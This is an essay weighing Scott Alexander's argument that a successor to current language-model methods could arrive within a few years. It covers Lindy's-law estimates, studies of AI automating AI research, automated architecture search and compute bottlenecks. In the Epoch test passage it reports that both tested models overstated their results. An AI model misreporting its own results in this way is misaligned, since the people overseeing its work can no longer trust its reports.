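Suppose notes and regular retraining can't replace continual learning, and general intelligence needs a new method. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagrees with the many people who conclude from this that AGI must be far away. He argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the new method could arrive about as soon as believers in scaling expect AGI.

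### Nine years since the transformer

Alexander starts by asking how large an advance the critics want. LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models, so he needs an advance as large as the transformer, which is nine years old. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. That advance would be closer in size to deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose today is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. There is a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter of the gap. In that case the nine years so far make up at least three-quarters of the gap, and at most three years remain. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next advance takes more than s further years is

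9 / (9 + s)

For deep learning, 16 replaces 9. The chance that the advance has arrived is then:

| Years from now | As large as the transformer | As large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 50 | 85% | 76% |

The distribution gives a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of deep learning arrives within five years and four months, which Alexander rounds to five years. It also has a long tail, with a one-in-ten chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 81 years.

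Alexander points out that three to five years is about what people who expect AGI from language models alone forecast. But he is comparing a one-in-four chance with their typical forecast. Someone who accepts his numbers should still expect a needed breakthrough to cause a delay, with a median of nine or 16 years. His argument does serve its intended purpose of countering the view that AGI is a problem for the distant future.

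### How far to trust the estimate

The result depends heavily on which milestone the count starts from. Alexander's list also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967, and chain of thought in 2024. Counting from 2024 gives a median wait of two years and a 25% chance of a breakthrough within eight months, while counting from 1967 gives a median wait of 59 years and a 25% chance within about 20 years. There is some case for starting in 2024, since ARC Prize ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models.

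Lindy's law also leaves out everything else a well-informed person might know. In 2009, it would have put the chance of deep learning arriving within a year at about 2%, although fast graphics chips and large image collections were already making it practical. A similar breakthrough may already exist today but be unrecognized because its advantage is still modest at small scale, as the transformer's was.

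A more serious problem is that the formula estimates the wait for *any* advance of that size. A new architecture could need a tenth of the computing power and still stop learning when its developer freezes the weights. If only one such advance in three removed the obstacle to AGI, the chance of finding one that did within three years would drop from 25% to a little over 8%. LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton also disagree about what the obstacle is, and if each is partly right, AGI may need several advances.

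Alexander considers whether the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that fields gain researchers as their problems get harder, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI has grown so fast that his estimate is probably too slow. As a rough calculation, if the number of researchers has risen by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, the next 3.2 years will contain as much research as the past nine. A Lindy estimate based on research effort instead of time would then have a median of 3.2 years. However, this assumes that the next discovery takes no more work than the last one, and that the new researchers are looking for it, although many of them are refining transformers.

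Developers would also have to scale up the new method. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says that developers spent most of that time building up scale and that the chips are now in place. Moonshot's work on linear attention supports him, since the company took the method from an experimental model to a flagship in about nine months. But researchers had already spent about five years making linear attention accurate enough for leading models. Large data centers shorten the scaling stage more than the research before it. A method that learns from physical experience would also need robots.

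### Changing methods only when the old one stops paying

Alexander also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He argues that companies won't risk switching to an unproven method while language models still turn more computing power into better results. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out existing proposals, after which progress would resume from where it left off at about the same rate. A forecaster who extends the current trend could therefore predict the pace correctly without foreseeing the change in method.

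The move to reasoning models went even more smoothly than that, because OpenAI released the first one five months before GPT-4.5 disappointed. But OpenAI kept the pretrained network and trained it further. A company that switched to something like JEPA would have to give up far more of what it had built.

The argument also assumes that progress will visibly stall. If LeCun is right that language models can keep improving without becoming generally intelligent, benchmark scores and revenue will keep rising, and nothing will prompt the companies to look for other approaches.

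In the meantime, the success of one method may draw resources away from the others. Chollet made this complaint about language models in 2024. Sara Hooker, then at Google, had described a related problem in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery": an idea can beat a better one because it suits the available chips and software. Transformers suit today's chips very well, and a rival has to compete with years of tuning. If nobody develops the rivals, companies won't have good proposals to choose from when they need them.

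The difference in resources is large. The $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised in March 2026 is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. But a startup with no product could hardly have raised a billion dollars for world models before language models made investors eager to fund AI. Alternatives probably now get more money but a smaller share of the total, and nobody can measure what researchers would have found in a less crowded field.

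### Will AI find it?

Altman bet that another architecture as important as the transformer remains to be found, and suggested using AI to look for it. Marcus notes that Altman didn't claim to have found one, and that 14 months earlier he had said OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can make a discovery of this kind, though a much smaller one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving models a problem that a recent human paper had solved, without showing them the paper. The human paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, replaces GRPO's equal credit for every token with a more precise signal. Given feedback on a failed attempt, the model identifies which tokens it would now choose differently and trains toward those choices. GPT-5.6 Sol's best idea achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If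 the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's would raise it to 51.5. Both models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI could invent it.

One method is a small sample, and the comparison is biased against the models. METR (2026) points out that records of research mostly preserve the ideas that worked. Other people may have tried the same problem and done no better than Sol. But other studies found the same weakness. Prime Intellect had agents compete, without internet access, to speed up the training of a small model. The best models did far better than the rest, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that in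 a 12-week study of 936 agents, only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 89% of comparable human papers. The agents' work was more rigorous, though.

OpenAI's figures on ordinary research work are much better. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that in October agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

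These tasks come after someone has decided what to try. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas in its recent models came from. The pretraining team credited people with all of the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some ideas had emerged in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

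This is better evidence about the next few years than the Epoch test because it concerns real models and shows a change between two releases, but it consists of only a handful of recollections. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, so people would still have to make the shifts themselves for now. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, estimates of the wait based on the pace of human research will be out of date.

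### Architectures from automated search

Developers have used programs to search for better network designs for almost a decade, and some of the results reached large models. In 2017 a search at Google picked out an activation function, a small formula that a network applies to its internal numbers:

f(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

Other researchers had already proposed it by hand. A variant, SwiGLU, is now part of many language models, including Meta's Llama. In 2019 Google used a search that imitates evolution to modify the transformer, and built its 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot Meena on the result. For its next chatbot, LaMDA, Google went back to a more ordinary transformer. In 2025 Nvidia used a search to cut Llama 3.1 from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion by choosing versions of individual layers that need less computation.

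Automated search has found useful parts and savings, but it hasn't replaced the transformer. In these cases, people also decided in advance what the program could vary. ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is more ambitious because it forms its own hypotheses about what to change. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that it ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 linear-attention designs that beat the best existing ones in controlled tests. The experiments took 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a graphics chip), or about 11 each. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, roughly 250,000 times as much as one experiment. A design that does better in small experiments may lose its advantage long before it reaches V3's scale. All 105 designs are also variations on a kind of layer that people had already invented.

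### Is computing power the limit?

A proof checker can test a mathematical idea with little compute, but testing a new training method requires a training run. If experiments are the scarce resource, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one resource makes up for a lack of another. Here the resources are research labor and computing power. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage. With computing power held fixed and both resources equally important at the start, the pace of research would change like this:

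| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 2.6 | 4.6× | 35× |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from the staff and computing budgets of four AI companies. They got about 2.6 when they counted total computing power, but roughly zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of the best current models. So the dispute depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Ho and Whitfill now argue that the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

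Recent evidence from inside the companies is mixed. After 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident this was not caused by faster growth in training compute. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. It also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes that it was not confident of this. If σ were zero, AI assistance could hardly have had such an effect. But the measure covers well-defined tasks, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks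 from the public version.

Computing power seems scarce at OpenAI. The company's September report calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. When new security rules in August reduced the chips available for Astra experiments by 59%, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity within a week, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. In the November survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep coding agents for three months. If those two losses would be equally bad, a given share of computing power is somewhat harder to spare than the same share of staff, as one would expect when agents can do part of the staff's work.

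In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is one of the more skeptical estimates, but a search for one new method doesn't need a self-sustaining loop and could succeed with a temporary boost.

Today's agents seem to run short of good ideas before they run short of chips, though chips would matter more if the agents were better. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that computing power was not the bottleneck for the automated researchers it tested, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the agents' shortcomings to a lack of creativity and judgment.

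Discovering the transformer took little computing power. Google trained the larger version in the original paper on eight GPUs for three and a half days, or 672 GPU-hours, and it beat the best translation systems of the time. A university, or a few agents working over a weekend, could find a successor whose advantage was as clear at small scale. If the advantage appears only in the largest training runs, only the companies with the most invested in the current method will be able to find it.
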